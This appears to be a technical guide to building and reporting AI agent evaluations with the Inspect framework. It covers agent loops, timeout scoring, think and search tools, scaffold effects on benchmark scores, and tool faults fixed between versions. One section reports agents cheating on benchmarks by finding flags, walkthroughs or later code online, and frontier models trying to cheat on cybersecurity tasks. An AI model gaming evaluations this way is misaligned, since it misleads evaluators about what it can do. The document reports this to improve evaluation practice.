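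A full context window also stops the agent by default. Setting `truncation="auto"` lets the agent continue by removing about 30% of the conversation, but the conversation may then never reach its message limit. A token or time limit is a safer way to stop the agent in that case. Alternatively, *compaction* shortens the model's input while Inspect keeps the full message history.

### A simpler loop with use_tools() and generate()

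An evaluator can provide the same tools without `react()`:

```python
solver=[
    use_tools([bash(timeout=60), text_editor(timeout=60)]),
    generate(),
]
```

`generate()` also runs tool calls and returns their results to the model, but it stops at the first reply without a tool call. It doesn't provide a `submit()` tool, prompt the model to continue, or allow repeated attempts.

Suppose the model reads `shapes.py` and replies, "I will now correct the formula," without calling the editor. With `generate()`, the sample ends there and the test fails, whereas `react()` prompts the model to continue, so it may finish the repair. A score difference between the two setups can therefore reflect how often a model stops early as well as how well it repairs code.

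The simpler loop suits tasks where the model's final message is the answer, such as a calculation with a Python tool. For longer work, `react()` is the better default. With `submit=False`, `react()` also stops when the model makes no tool call, unless the evaluator supplies a custom rule for continuing.

### Slow programs and sandbox failures

If the test exceeds its 30-second limit, the scorer uses the `reason` field of `SandboxTimeoutError` to decide whether to mark the answer wrong or report a sandbox failure:

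| Reason | Meaning | Result in this task |
|---|---|---|
| `"command"` | The program ran past its time limit | Incorrect |
| `"no_response"` | The sandbox did not reply in time | Sample error |
| `"unknown"` | The provider cannot identify the cause | Sample error |
| `None` | The provider does not classify timeouts | Incorrect |

Scoring a `None` timeout as a wrong answer follows the practice from before UK AISI added the field, when code benchmarks scored every timeout that way. A stricter scorer can raise an error for every value except `"command"`. It would never count an unexplained timeout against the model, but on a provider that doesn't classify timeouts, every endless loop would become a sample error and normally be left out of the average.

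The classification can misidentify the cause of a failure. For example, a program that uses up the machine's memory might stop the sandbox from replying, and the scorer would then exclude a sample that failed because of the model's own code. If many samples end in `"no_response"`, the evaluator should check whether the same ones fail again on a rerun.

### Adding search or think to the task

Adding `web_search("tavily")` to the tool list would let the model look up documentation or a published fix. This would probably make no difference for the two short functions in `shapes.py`. In a task built from a public bug report, the model might find the original fix, and the score would then partly measure its ability to search.

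The message limit would also affect models differently. A search through Tavily normally adds two messages, while built-in searches can take place within a single response. For Claude, Cloudflare's *Web Search* describes searches and their results as parts of the model's response. A limit of 40 messages would therefore restrict searches through Tavily much more than built-in ones. Anthropic's `max_uses` option sets a separate cap on Claude's searches.

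Adding `think()` would leave the sandbox and the scorer unchanged. Each separate thought would use a model call and normally two messages, which is wasteful for a one-line repair. The tool might be worthwhile in a larger program with several failing tests, where the model has to compare possible causes before editing. An evaluator can test this by running the task with and without the tool, using the same model, reasoning settings and limits, and checking the transcripts for whether the model called it.

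## What experiments, published evaluations and the release record show

In March 2025, Anthropic compared results with and without a think tool, and UK AISI's advice on `think()` follows those findings. Most of the evidence on the other tools comes from comparisons of whole agents, published evaluations that name their tools, and Inspect's changelog.

### The think tool experiments

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) reports tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks. In the first, τ-bench, the model works as a customer service agent that talks to a simulated user, follows a company's policy and changes records through tools. The main measure, pass^k, is the probability that *k* independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks, so pass^1 is the ordinary success rate.

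| Domain | Set-up | pass^1 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | Baseline | 0.370 |
| Airline | Think tool and optimised prompt | 0.570 |
| Retail | Baseline | 0.783 |
| Retail | Extended thinking | 0.770 |
| Retail | Think tool, no added prompt | 0.812 |

The 20-point airline gain is the larger one, but Anthropic got it by adding both the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about customers' requests. The tool without this prompt beat the baseline but did only about as well as extended thinking. Anthropic did not test the prompt without the tool, so nobody can tell how much of the gain the prompt would have produced by itself.

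The retail test isolates the tool's effect better because only the tool differed from the baseline. The tool raised the score by 2.9 points, and it also helped when the model had to succeed in all five attempts (0.626 with the tool against 0.583 without it).

On the second benchmark, SWE-bench, Anthropic compared 30 "samples" with a think tool and 144 without, and found an average improvement of 1.6% (p < 0.001). These samples are probably runs of the whole benchmark, because the reported effect size of 1.47 implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and pass-or-fail results on single problems would have one of nearly 50. On a benchmark of 500 problems, 1.6 points is eight more problems solved. This is good evidence of a small effect for one model in one company's set-up.

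Anthropic saw no improvement on tasks that needed a single tool call or several parallel ones, or on simple instructions.

In December 2025, Anthropic began recommending extended thinking over the think tool, citing improvements to extended thinking but giving no new scores. This was within nine months of the experiment, in which extended thinking had done slightly worse than the baseline on the retail test. Docker's *Think Tool*, the documentation for a similar tool, also describes such tools as unnecessary for models with built-in reasoning, but reports no test. There seems to be no independent repeat of the experiment on a 2026 model, so the benefit of adding `think()` to a current one is unknown.

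### Same model, different agent

Several groups have kept the model fixed and changed the *scaffold*, meaning the tools, prompts and loop around it. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that switching scaffolds changed results on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on overall performance.

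METR found a smaller effect from changing the agent. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), replacing the default agents with those two commercial products made no large difference for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Both findings can be right because the tasks and agents differed. METR also notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its own tasks allow no human input.

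The nearest thing to a test of Inspect itself is in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR was moving from Vivaria, its in-house evaluation system, to Inspect, and ran five models on the same tasks in both:

| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
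| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The uncertainty is large, with a confidence interval of 106 to 1,258 minutes for Opus 4.5 in Inspect. Comparing scores task by task is more sensitive, and GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria on that measure. METR suspects that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. When METR ran three of the models on its new, larger set of tasks, the gap nearly vanished, with o3 reaching 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. The choice of system seems to matter little for most models, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools from that of the prompts or anything else that changed in the move.

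### Web access and answers found online

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported on using AI to search CAISI's old transcripts for cheating. In at least 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, agents succeeded by finding flags or walkthroughs online. In at least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs, they succeeded by consulting newer versions of the code. The search may have missed other cases.

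The Cybench agents searched the internet with their coding tools. According to NIST, its centre CAISI had allowed internet access for SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install packages. A model in a container with internet access can therefore reach the web even when the task leaves out `web_search()`.

NIST reports that Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found models using search tools to look up benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15% on the questions whose answers the models had found there, so the effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller.

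More recent models still do this. UK AISI found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, sometimes by searching for answers online, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### Published evaluations that name their tools

Three evaluations built on Inspect come with fairly detailed descriptions of their tools and limits. In the first, UK AISI and its collaborators studied how scores change with the number of tokens a model may use (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The second is Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The third is *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of scientific research tasks from the Allen Institute for AI.

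| Evaluation | Tools | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| McFadyen and colleagues | Bash and Python on three of the five main benchmarks, none on the other two | 180 seconds per tool call; 5 to 30 million tokens per run |
| Epoch AI | Bash, Inspect's `text_editor()`, and a patch tool in OpenAI's format | 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million cached reads per problem; no network |
| Bragg and colleagues | Their own Python notebook and literature search | 5 minutes per notebook cell by default; search results cut off by date |

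McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI through a ReAct-style agent, five times per task in each condition. They then compared the scores at typical published token budgets with the scores at much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
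| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so a larger budget can raise a score without extra commands or searches. Typical budgets on the last two benchmarks were already large, so the small gains there don't mean that limits are unimportant for them.

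Allowing a model to submit again also raised the success rate, by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.4 on TerminalBench, averaged over runs with and without feedback on whether an answer was correct. These figures count a run as solved if any submission was right. McFadyen and colleagues rescored the runs without feedback and confirmed that this is more generous than judging the last answer. The study is strong evidence about budgets and submission rules, but it kept the tools and the 180-second limit the same, so it cannot show what either contributed.

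Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 do not run reliably on its systems. It also deletes each repository's history after the bug report, since that history would include the human fix. In February 2026 it upgraded the scaffold, the environments and the token limits together, and the scores of the models it retested rose significantly. Because all three changed at once, the rise cannot be attributed to the editor or any other tool.

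AstaBench shows how much the agent can matter even when the model and the tasks stay the same. Bragg and colleagues ran GPT-5 in a ReAct agent and in Smolagents Coder, an agent that acts by writing Python code:

| Tasks | ReAct | Smolagents Coder |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44.0 | 37.5 |
| Coding and running experiments | 55.0 | 30.9 |
| Whole research projects | 36.1 | 46.5 |

Neither agent is consistently better, and with Claude Sonnet 4 the overall scores were much closer (40.1 and 38.1). Bragg and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's developer may have tuned it for ReAct-style work. AstaBench provides little evidence about Inspect's own tools because it replaces them. Its notebook keeps variables between calls, unlike `python()`, and its literature search can exclude papers published after a fixed date, which makes results easier to reproduce than with a live web search.

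None of the three isolates the effect of an Inspect tool. That would require comparing runs with the same model, prompt and limits, for example with and without `text_editor()`.

### How tool behaviour changes between versions

UK AISI released 24 versions of Inspect between 16 September and 31 October 2026, about one every two days. Several of them corrected faults that a model could run into during a task. The possible effects in this table are inferences from the UK AISI changelog, which describes only the changes:

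| Fixed in | Earlier behaviour | Possible effect on a sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.267 (22 September) | `bash_session()` typed "None" when the model submitted a line without text | A program waiting for Enter receives the wrong input |
| 0.3.267 (22 September) | Inspect dropped some `code_execution()` calls from Grok models when server-side execution was off | The model never gets its result |
| 0.3.278 (9 October) | Forced web searches failed on Claude 4.6 and later | The sample stops, or the model answers without searching |
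| 0.3.282 (19 October) | Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated tool calls after receiving a result | The model uses up its messages or tokens |
| 0.3.287 (31 October) | `exec_remote()` lost some command output | An error message or test result goes missing |

An installer might ask where to put its files and accept the suggested directory when the user presses Enter. With the first fault, a model that pressed Enter would have sent "None", and the installer might have created a directory with that name. The model might then have looked for the program in the usual place and concluded that the installation had failed. At an ordinary shell prompt, the same fault would usually have produced only a "command not found" message.

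The last fault matters mainly for custom tools and agents that call `exec_remote()`, which starts a command in the sandbox and then polls for its output. The `bash()` tool uses `exec()` instead.

Version 0.3.278 also made `web_search()` apply the `type` option for Claude. In earlier versions, evaluators who set that option to keep the older search tool may not have got it. A comparison between two Claude models could therefore have used two different search tools, and this would not have been visible in the task's code.

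Changes outside the tools also affect scores. Since version 0.3.270, the `f1()` scorer has counted repeated words, which can raise or lower a score. Versions 0.3.281 and 0.3.283 changed how Inspect counts working time, so a sample near its `working_limit` may now stop earlier or later. Security fixes can also affect scores if a task relied on access that a newer version restricts.

A changelog entry does not show how often a fault occurred, and it normally omits when the fault first appeared and whether the models recovered. The effect on a score depends on the share of samples in which the fault occurs and how often it turns a pass into a failure. If a fault affected 5% of Epoch AI's 484 problems and changed the outcome in a fifth of those, the model would lose about five problems, or one percentage point, which is enough to hide most of the 1.6-point gain in Anthropic's SWE-bench experiment.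 To measure the actual loss, an evaluator has to search the transcripts for the fault and rerun the affected samples on a corrected version.

Readers can't do any of this if a report leaves out the set-up. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 papers, model announcements and leaderboards for the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no cap on turns. Epoch AI keeps a better record. When it upgraded Inspect on 13 February 2026, it gave the benchmark a new version number, although it expected no effect on scores.

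For an Inspect evaluation, most of the necessary detail fits in a few lines:

```text
Inspect 0.3.287, react() agent, one submission
Tools: bash(timeout=180), text_editor(timeout=180)
Sandbox: Docker, image fixed by digest, no network
Limits per sample: 2M tokens, 60 minutes of working time
```
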